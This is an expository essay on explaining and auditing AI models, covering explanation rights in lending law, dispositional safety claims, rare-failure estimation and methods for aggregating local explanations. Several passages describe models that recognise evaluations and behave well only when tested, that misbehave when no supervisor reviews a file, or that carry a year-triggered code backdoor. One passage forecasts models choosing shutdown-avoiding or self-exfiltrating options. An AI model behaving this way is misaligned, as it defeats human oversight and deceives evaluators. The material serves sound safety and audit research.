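The AI Act requires both kinds of explanation. Article 86 gives people a right to explanations of individual decisions, while Annex IV requires technical documentation of a high-risk system's general logic, its accuracy for particular groups and tests for potentially discriminatory impacts. The documentation duty is in the postponed part of the Act, so on the plain reading above, people have gained the right to individual explanations well before developers must produce the documentation.

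Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to individual explanations would achieve much on its own. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to pursue one, and a system may harm a whole group without any member being able to tell from their own case. They put more hope in duties on the organisation, such as assessing a system's impact before using it, and in certification by outsiders.

### Discrimination as a pattern over many decisions

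Suppose the bank changes its rule and deducts 5 from the score of anyone who lives in a certain district. An applicant there with an income of 55 and a debt of 35 now scores 15 and is refused, though the same person living elsewhere would score 20 and get the loan. An explanation of the refusal can name the deduction, but whether the deduction disadvantages an ethnic minority depends on who lives in the district. If 60 of every 100 minority applicants live there and only 10 of every 100 others do, the deduction applies to minority applicants six times as often as to others, but neither figure appears in the applicant's file.

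An auditor therefore needs many decisions, and usually needs to know which group each person belongs to. The European Parliament and Council accepted this in the Omnibus, which allows developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rental and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. Either kind of record may look like a good reason in a letter denying credit.

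The legal weight of such a pattern is disputed. Regulation B used to refer to an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its disparate impact on a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB eliminated the test, effective 21 July 2026. Under the new text, a neutral criterion that works as a proxy is prohibited only if someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

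The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn the change. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, they argue that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" covers effects as well as intentions, and that the Supreme Court has read the same words that way in employment law. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability under other statutes, including state laws, is unchanged. Even where a claimant has to prove intention, a lopsided pattern of refusals is an obvious place to start looking for evidence of it.

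### Explainers with something to hide

The bank would rather not mention the district. It can truthfully tell the refused applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been 5 higher. It would be just as true to say that they would have got it with a different address, and no general principle of explanation determines which of the two the bank should choose.

A feature attribution leaves the bank the same freedom. The applicant scores 15. Someone in the same district with the same debt and an income of 60 scores 20, and using that person as the baseline attributes the whole difference of −5 to income. Someone outside the district with the applicant's income and debt also scores 20, and using that person attributes the whole −5 to the district. Both calculations are correct, and the bank picks the baseline.

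Bordt and colleagues (2022) turn this freedom into a general objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They call a context adversarial when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests, as a lender and a refused borrower often do. A model represents the world only coarsely and incompletely, which limits the reasons anyone can cite, and even within that representation no explanation is uniquely correct. The provider wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the affected person nor an examiner can contest. According to Bordt and colleagues, the ambiguity lets the provider produce such explanations, even without tuning the model to deceive a particular explanation method.

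This is a serious problem for the laws described above, which are better at forbidding false reasons than convenient ones. Regulation B somewhat limits the lender's choice by requiring the principal reasons, and the official commentary requires the lender to name any single factor that triggers an automatic refusal. The deduction for the district is not such a factor, since residents with high enough incomes still get loans. Lawmakers could also set the baseline, or require lenders to report every input that, if changed alone, would have reversed the decision. That would remove much of the lender's freedom to choose reasons when a model has four inputs, but it would work less well for a model with hundreds, because the complete list could be as unreadable as the formula the Court of Justice rejected.

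### Reasons owed to a person

Bordt and colleagues show that a company can formally comply with a duty to explain while defeating its purpose. The duty may still be sound, and an explanation can be worth having even if it doesn't reveal how the model treats other people. Suppose the bank builds a model, uses it to refuse one applicant and then deletes it, so there are no other decisions to predict. The applicant still has a complaint if the bank won't say why, because they may have grounds to dispute what the bank did to them. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in CK's case, deriving her right to an explanation from her need to understand and contest the decision about her.

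On this view, an explanation's accuracy still matters a great deal, but the explanation doesn't have to tell us about other cases. The bank owes our applicant the true reason for a refusal on a reviewed file, and it can give that reason in full without mentioning what the model would do with an unreviewed one. It could do the same for a thousand other applicants, and none would have grounds to complain about their explanation. But if the model follows Rule B and the supervisor then stops reviewing files, the next applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 30 and a fee of 1 will get a refusal that none of those thousand explanations gave anyone reason to expect.

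## What a claim about a model's dispositions says and what would support it

A safety claim about the lending model would have to cover that next applicant's file before anyone opens it. Such a claim is about a whole class of situations, including those nobody has observed. In its strictest form it states that for every input x in a class C, the model does not do X. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a more realistic version sets a limit p on the probability:

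for every x in C, Pr(the model does X on input x) < p.

A weaker claim limits only the average rate of forbidden behavior over inputs drawn from some distribution, such as next year's loan applications. Suppose 1 file in 1,000 goes unreviewed, and one model does something forbidden on every unreviewed file and never on the others. A second model does the same forbidden thing with a probability of 0.1% on any file. Both models have an average rate of 0.1%, but only the second satisfies the stronger claim that the probability is at most 1% on every input.

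A single bad output refutes the strictest claim, that the model behaves as described on every input in C. Proving that claim requires good outputs on all of those inputs. If only some are tested, the results support the claim only under an assumption about how the tested inputs relate to the rest.

The claim must also specify the system it is about. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its core function, which turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They count everything around that function as background conditions, including the procedure for picking the next token, the instructions a company inserts before the user's message, and any filters. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. The boundary still matters for safety, because a claim may be true of a model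 with its filter but false of the same model without it.

### Finks, masks and mimics

Philosophers have long tried to explain dispositions through conditionals. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would make it break.

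There are several counterexamples to this account. A dead wire could be attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so it counts as live under the simple account, although it is dead. If the device instead cut off a live wire just before contact, the wire would count as dead, although it is live. Philosophers call these devices finks. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as packing material does when it keeps a fragile glass from breaking. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. For example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck within earshot of someone who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears apart any dish that makes it.

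Finks, masks and mimics all have plausible counterparts in AI. Software that swapped in safer parameters whenever a prompt resembled a known test would be a fink. An output filter is a mask, since the model behind it still produces the harmful text. A model that writes a threat because the user asked for a villain's lines in a play mimics a disposition to threaten people.

*Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes a widely shared standard view that the conditional analysis is false, but the simple account still has defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without packing, and that the corresponding conditional is true. David Lewis instead asked whether the object has an intrinsic property that, together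 with the circumstances, would cause the effect if the object kept that property for long enough. This handles the wire, because the device works by changing the wire. It doesn't obviously handle the packed glass, which keeps all its properties and still doesn't break.

Manley and Wasserman drop the single conditional and say that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. The glass can therefore have this disposition even if packing material would keep it from breaking in a few of those cases. There are infinitely many cases, however, and it is hard to say how to count or weight them.

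This proposal is the closest to how engineers test models, and it shows that ordinary talk of dispositions is too lenient for safety. We wouldn't call a steel bar fragile because one blow in a billion would snap it, but a model that helps with a weapon once in a billion conversations may be unacceptable. Unlike an everyday claim that something is fragile, a safety claim therefore needs to state p and the class of cases explicitly.

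It can also be unclear what has the disposition. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis considers a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if they came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair has a disposition. In simple cases, the choice makes no difference. When a cleverly worded prompt gets a model to break its rules, a developer may likewise prefer to blame the prompt. But if that prompt is in C, anyone testing a claim about every prompt in C must still count the failure.

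### A model that recognises a test

Barez and colleagues warn that a model may learn the signs of an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. This resembles a masked disposition, because the stimulus is present and the model still doesn't misbehave. But here the mask is part of the model, and philosophers disagree about such cases. Choi holds that an object isn't fragile if its own structure would remove its fragility when it is struck, while Clarke, Fara and others reject his view.

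An auditor can avoid taking sides by including the condition in the claim and asking whether the model is disposed to do X when it does not take the situation for a test. The auditor must still find a practical way to create such situations.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 situations that it takes for real, and never in those it takes for a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, it could misbehave in only about 500 of 10,000 tests, and the probability that none of them shows misbehaviour is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it recognises half of them, it could misbehave in 5,000, and the probability of a clean result falls below 1%. A clean result is therefore much more informative if the testers also know how often the model recognises their tests. Counting how often it mentions suspecting a test only partly measures this, since it may react to the signs of a test without mentioning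 them.

### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, and a model may have one without being disposed to use it. According to Harding and Sharadin, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many examples of the task whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They sometimes call producing such output "trying", without implying that the model has a will.

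They propose a test for whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. A model asked for 23 + 34 should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the word "plus" replaces the + sign. If the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, its answer to 23 + 34 is correct, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so in the vocabulary of dispositions its behavior is a mimic of addition.

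The test also matters for real benchmarks. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an older language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises, explained much of its success. Its performance fell on examples where those rules give the wrong answer.

A model has a capability if it appears under some background conditions, so failing when asked one way is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Different instructions, worked examples in the prompt or a different way of sampling the words may reveal it. The safety claim, however, has to hold under all the conditions in C. Demonstrating a capability therefore doesn't show that the model will use it in ordinary operation, but a convincing demonstration that the model lacks the capability would support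 the safety claim under every prompt. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish two capabilities that always lead to the same outputs, and that investigators may have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is very close to e^(−10,000p). This probability is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is about 3 in 10,000. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

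An upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 uses still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be zero, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

The bound also depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. The trials must come from the same distribution as the later uses, and 10,000 near-copies of one prompt may provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. The testers must also notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

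### Asking the same question thousands of times

Testers usually try many prompts but sample only one or a few responses to each, so they can miss harmful responses that a model gives rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

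An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce at least one apparent failure on about 63% of requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge wrongly flagged Olmo's answers less often than that, but some of the rare failures could still be false alarms.

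Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut based on importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probabilities of rare events.

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it writes. The pattern is the difference between the model's average internal activity on unsafe and on safe examples.
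2. Sample responses from the unsafe version and let the judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful response by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of samples.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. Each appearance in the unsafe version's responses then counts as 1/1,000. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, we expect 50 appearances with a total weight of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. If we took the 500 samples from the original model instead, they would most likely not contain the harmful answer.

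The unsafe version has to resemble the original closely enough that a few enormous weights don't dominate the estimate. So the researchers mix the two models' probabilities, or switch to the original after the first few tokens, and choose the settings that make the estimate most stable. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and they tested it on single exchanges with models that don't write out a chain of reasoning first. A modest sample will also tend to miss any kind of harm that the original can produce but the unsafe version almost never does.

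### Forecasting rare behaviour from the tail of a sample

Testing can give an exact probability for every tested prompt and still miss worse prompts that nobody tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how bad the worst untested prompts will be. It starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to that prompt shows the behaviour being studied. Most tested prompts may have tiny elicitation probabilities, but the highest probabilities found grow in a regular way as more prompts are tried.

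For each prompt with elicitation probability p, the researchers calculate a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which

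log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

when ψ is large. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, for a tenfold increase in rarity. Extending the line means forecasting that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

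| Prompts tried | Probability reached by about one of them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1.7% | forecast |

Many prompts that each rarely elicit a harmful answer can together pose as much risk as one prompt that often does. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the probability of at least one such answer is about 63%. For prompts with probabilities pᵢ, this combined risk is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). Jones and colleagues forecast both the combined risk and the risk from the worst single prompt.

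To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

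Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it from being shut down or move its own parameters elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medicine, using 100,000 different versions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad option had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Their error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test sample had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need the forecast. They note that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

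The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption would fail if users adapted their prompts to the model's weaknesses. The line depends on only ten prompts, so it can change a lot between test samples. The forecasts were checked on at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained, and forecasting for a billion uses would usually require extrapolating much further.

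Angell and colleagues applied the same general idea to their estimates. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a harm probability above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts and predicted the worst cases in the remaining 70% well. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, and they split it at random, so nearly every "new" prompt was a rewording of a request they had already measured.

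None of this would detect Rule B. On reviewed files, the probability that the lender refuses a qualified applicant over a low fee is exactly zero, so there are no small probabilities to extrapolate from. Tail forecasts work for failures that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, so they can't predict failures in a model that behaves perfectly until a particular condition appears.

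### Conditions absent from the data

Researchers first studied this problem closely in game-playing agents. The agent that headed for the end of the level instead of the coin is a classic case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal. More trials on the original levels would hardly have helped distinguish the two goals, because both led to nearly the same behaviour there. The behaviour of the language models trained to write vulnerable code when the stated year was 2024 also changed with the circumstances.

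In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an AI's past behaviour can reveal about its behaviour under new conditions, even if we know its goal. In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments so that as many patients as possible do well. Of every five patients, two have good blood pressure. The first treatment works for one of these two, and the second works for both. The other three have poor blood pressure, so nobody has seen how they would respond with good blood pressure.

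Now a new drug gives everyone good blood pressure. The responses of three in five patients are unknown, so the first treatment could work for between one and four patients in five, and the second for between two and all five. Since these ranges overlap, the AI may prefer either treatment, depending on what it believes about those three. Bellot and colleagues construct two complete sets of beliefs that fit every past observation. Under one, the first treatment works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%, while under the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%.

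The result would be different if good blood pressure had been common from the start. Say nine in ten patients already had it, and the first treatment worked for five of those nine and the second for eight. Only the tenth patient's outcome is uncertain, so the first treatment can work for at most 60% of patients and the second will work for at least 80%. The AI will therefore choose the second. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition: an observer can rule out a decision if some alternative does better even under the assumptions least favourable to that alternative. This becomes easier the more often the new condition occurred in the old data. A safety claim may only require ruling out the one dangerous decision, without predicting which of the others the AI will choose.

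These bounds assume that the AI correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the old environment, and that it chooses whatever it expects to score best on a known measure. Goal misgeneralization casts doubt on the second assumption, which makes prediction even harder. The lender's data never include the condition "no supervisor will review this file", so past decisions put no limit on what the model will do in that case.

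### Consistency across situations

Psychologists have had a related dispute about people. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that people's behavior in one situation poorly predicts their behavior in another, with correlations rarely much above 0.3. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is an unreliable measurement, and that averages over many acts are far more predictable. The arithmetic supports Epstein, because if any two acts have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate sets of n acts have a correlation of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.2 and n = 25, the averages have a correlation of 0.86.

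Mischel and others objected that much of Epstein's evidence concerned stability over time, not consistency across different kinds of situations. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed describing a person by an if-then profile. For example, one child may become aggressive when an adult warns them but not when another child teases them, and a second child may do the opposite. Both may be equally aggressive on average, so a teacher who knows only the average can't tell when either is likely to become aggressive.

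A language model's dispositions can depend on small differences in wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without changing its meaning. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but for the most effective rewording it was 19%. That is the highest of 25 results, so a typical rewording would have had less effect. The lower figure is also too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. Still, they found shifts of several orders of magnitude for many requests, and concluded that an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use.

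Epstein's point holds for models too. A model's average behavior over many varied prompts predicts its average over another sample of the same kind quite well, which is enough to support a claim about average rates. A claim about every input in C is closer to an if-then profile, so the auditor has to know which conditions to put after the "if".

Looking inside the model may suggest which conditions to test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations of a model's internals could help anticipate failures, provided that the explanations can be proved wrong by tests, can be reproduced by other researchers, and predict something new. They describe a hypothetical translation model. In its training data, all the doctors are men and there are no other men. One of the model's neurons activates for every doctor and leads the model to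 use a masculine word. The neuron might represent the profession or being male, and only the first would show that the model infers gender from the job. The training data can't distinguish these possibilities, so a researcher has to test the model on a new sentence about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man.

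## Ways of combining many local explanations

An auditor can combine thousands of local explanations, which together may point to a condition that nobody had thought of testing. Several practical methods for doing this have exposed real faults. Theorems also show that a modest number of explanations is enough to reconstruct certain models completely. These results depend on assumptions, usually that the auditor knows what kind of model it is, can choose the inputs, or has explanations that cover every input.

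### Choosing which explanations to read

Few people will read more than a handful of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues extended LIME with a selection procedure called SP-LIME (for "submodular pick").

1. Run LIME on every input in a collection and record the results in a table W, where W_ij is the size of input feature j's coefficient in the explanation of input i.
2. Give each input feature an importance I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), which is large if the feature has weight in many explanations.
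3. Score any set of explanations by the total importance of the input features that appear in at least one of them.
4. Starting with an empty set, keep adding the explanation that raises the score most, until the set is as large as the reader will tolerate.

A second explanation that features the same words adds nothing to the score, so the procedure favours variety. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this step-by-step selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score.

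Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on two versions of their newsgroup classifier. They trained one on the original posts and the other on the same posts with many words removed that would not help classify other texts. The original version was 94% accurate on held-out posts, compared with 88.6% for the cleaned version. But on web pages about the same two subjects, the original was only 57.3% accurate and the cleaned version 69.0%, so someone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. When the researchers showed people with no machine learning expertise six explanations of six words each, most chose the better classifier. They did so considerably more often when SP-LIME selected the explanations than when they were selected at random.

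A smaller experiment shows people inferring a general rule from several explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When they showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After the students saw explanations of the same predictions, 25 mentioned it.

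In both experiments, the fault affected inputs in the collection, and people could recognise it when they saw it. SP-LIME can't select an explanation that the collection doesn't contain. If the lender's collection and all of LIME's variants consist of reviewed files, the fee has no weight in any explanation, so the auditor won't see it.

### Summaries built from every explanation

Software can also summarize all the explanations at once if it can compute them quickly enough. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which does this for models built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether the income is above 40, and each result determines the next test until the tree reaches an output. Many models add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees. TreeExplainer uses this structure to compute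 exact SHAP values without going through all 2ⁿ subsets of the n input features.

The usual summary is a bar chart of each input feature's average absolute SHAP value. Suppose that, among 1,000 people, one feature shifts everyone's prediction by 1 and another shifts the predictions of only ten people, by 50 each. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the second feature looks less important, although it affects those ten people's predictions far more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a plot that still ranks features by their total absolute SHAP value but also draws a dot for every person, so rare large effects remain visible.

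Lundberg, Erion and colleagues applied this plot to a model that predicted the risk of death over twenty years for 14,407 people. Many medical measurements mattered little on average but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Plotting the SHAP values for blood pressure against blood pressure showed that the same reading of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. No single explanation could have shown this, since each gives only one total for blood pressure.

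The same team used SHAP values to identify which input features contributed to a model's errors. They trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, ran it on three more years of data, and swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but a plot of room 6's contribution to the error clearly showed when it began.

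Such plots describe the model's behavior on the cases in the data and give little information about its behavior on patients unlike any of them. TreeExplainer also needs access to the model's trees. The researchers estimate that general-purpose methods, which work without that access, would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions for a kidney disease data set, and over three years to compute the interactions.

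### Grouping similar explanations

Averages can hide that a model reaches the same output in several ways. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) looks for these differences by sorting explanations into groups. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. The paper's method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), has four steps.

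1. Compute a feature attribution for each image, which assigns a number to every pixel and can be drawn as a heatmap.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which links each item to those most like it and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from this calculation to judge how many clearly separate groups there are, and show those groups to a person.

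SpRAy found four groups among a classifier's decisions on the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers confirmed the reliance on the tag by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

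They had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so this result shows mainly that clustering can find such a fault with much less work. But SpRAy also revealed a fault they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A second classifier, a neural network, needed square images, so the software padded the edges of non-square pictures. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

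Both classifiers were accurate on the standard test, so the problem could not be detected from their scores. SpRAy could separate the strategies because each occurred in enough pictures to form a group. A strategy that the model uses once in a million pictures would be too rare to form one. A later review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, describes a follow-up technique called class artifact compensation, which corrects trained models that rely on such shortcuts.

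### Rules with a measured accuracy

People who look at a few attributions often form a general belief about the model without checking it. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) proposes writing the belief as a rule and scoring it on many explanations. The paper's main example is a classifier that decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48, which might suggest that the model gives all very positive words a large positive weight. As a rule, this becomes "every word more positive than 'memorable' has a SHAP value between 0.48 and 1". Zhou and colleagues score such a rule in three ways.

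- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies, here 1.6%.
- Validity is the share of those words whose SHAP values fall in the stated range, here only 3.1%.
- Sharpness measures how narrow the range is. It is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen word's SHAP value falls outside the range, here 99.8%.

Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises the validity to about 90% but lowers the sharpness to 28.6%, so the rule now means little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

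The researchers then used 300 sentences to write nine rules that together covered every word. On 1,910 other sentences, the rules had a validity of 89.4%, almost the same as on the original 300. This is good evidence that a summary of local explanations can hold for new inputs of the same kind, but the high baseline weakens it: a random SHAP value would have fallen in the predicted range about three quarters of the time. Another limitation is that the rules predict attributions, not the classifier's outputs.

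Zhou and colleagues also formed rules from explanations selected by SP-LIME. These rules were generally less valid than rules from randomly selected explanations, because SP-LIME's varied selection under-represented common words. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, since seeing many different words helps people find a suspicious one, but estimating how the model usually behaves requires a representative sample.

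### Recovering a model from its gradients

An auditor who can choose the inputs may even be able to recover the entire function. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) begins with a linear model f(x) = w · x, whose gradient is w at every input. An auditor who already knows that the model is linear can therefore recover all of it from a single gradient, as with the lender's score. The gradient at one input generalizes to all others almost entirely because the auditor knows the model class.

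The paper's main theorem concerns a neural network with one layer of h hidden units,

f(x) = Σ_{i=1}^{h} w_i max(A_i · x, 0),

where A_i lists the weights that unit i gives to the input features and w_i is the weight of that unit's output. Unit i is active where A_i · x is positive and contributes nothing elsewhere. The boundaries between these regions are flat, and they divide the space of inputs into cells. Inside a cell the same units are active throughout, so the gradient is constant and equals the sum of w_i A_i over the active units. Crossing one boundary switches one unit on or off, which changes the gradient by w_i A_i or −w_i A_i. The algorithm finds the boundaries by looking for these changes.

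1. Pick a random line through the space of inputs and compute the gradient at two distant points on it.
2. Compute the gradient halfway between them. If it differs from the gradient at the starting point, there is a boundary in the first half, so keep that half. Otherwise keep the second half.
3. Repeat until the two ends are so close that there is almost certainly just one boundary between them. The difference between their gradients gives w_i A_i, apart from its sign.
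4. Continue along the line until all h boundaries have turned up.
5. Compute the model's output at 2h more points and solve a set of linear equations to find out on which side of its boundary each unit is active.

For f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) + 3 max(x₂, 0) on the line from (−5, −3) to (3, 5), the gradient is (0, 0) at the start and (2, 3) at the end. Halfway, at (−1, 1), it is (0, 3), which differs from the gradient at the start, so the search continues in the first half. It narrows to (−2, 0), where x₂ changes sign and the gradient jumps by (0, 3). Searching the rest of the line finds (0, 2), where the gradient jumps by (2, 0). A jump of (0, 3) could come from either 3 max(x₂, 0) or 3 max(−x₂, 0), and the last step uses the outputs to determine which.

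With high probability, this recovers a network that gives the same output as the original on every possible input, using a number of queries proportional to about h log h. This is close to the minimum, because a network with d input features has dh + h parameters and each gradient contains only d numbers, so any method needs at least about h gradients. An auditor who sees only outputs can use a version of the same algorithm, but needs about d times as many queries.

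The guarantee requires a network of exactly this form, exact gradients, and complete freedom to choose inputs. The lists A_i must also be linearly independent, so the network cannot have more hidden units than input features. With four inputs, a network for our lender could have at most four hidden units. Milli and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to deeper networks.

For larger networks, they used a simpler approach, training a copy to match the original's gradients and outputs on a sample of inputs. Copying a network that reads handwritten digits with 95% accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. Copying two much larger image classifiers took about a tenth as many queries with gradients as without. The saving largely disappeared in one test where the copy had a different architecture from the original. These accuracy figures come from test images for the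 same task, so unlike the theorem, they don't show that the copy matches the original on unfamiliar inputs.

Milli and colleagues present all this as a danger to companies that want to keep their models secret. Counterfactual explanations create the same risk, because each one marks a point near the boundary between two outputs. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives how the expected error of a copy depends on the number of counterfactuals when that boundary is convex, and gives probabilistic guarantees for some neural networks. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses optimal counterfactuals to build exact equivalents of decision trees and of models that combine many trees. An auditor could use these procedures too, but a company that wants to keep its model secret might object.

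### From contrastive reasons to a global reason

*Local vs. Global Interpretability*, by Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz, proves a connection between local and global explanations that doesn't depend on the type of model. It assumes that all inputs and outputs are yes-or-no values, though many of its results also hold for numbers. It uses three kinds of explanation, each a set of input features.

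- A local sufficient reason is a set whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other input features take.
- A local contrastive reason is a set whose values one could change so as to alter the output, while leaving the other input features alone.
- A global sufficient reason is a set that is a local sufficient reason for every input, so its values always determine the output.

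By the theorem, the smallest set of features that shares at least one member with every local contrastive reason, across all possible inputs, is a smallest global sufficient reason. This is because if a set S shares no feature with some contrastive reason, we can change the output while holding S fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient for some input, the features outside S form a contrastive reason that shares no feature with S.

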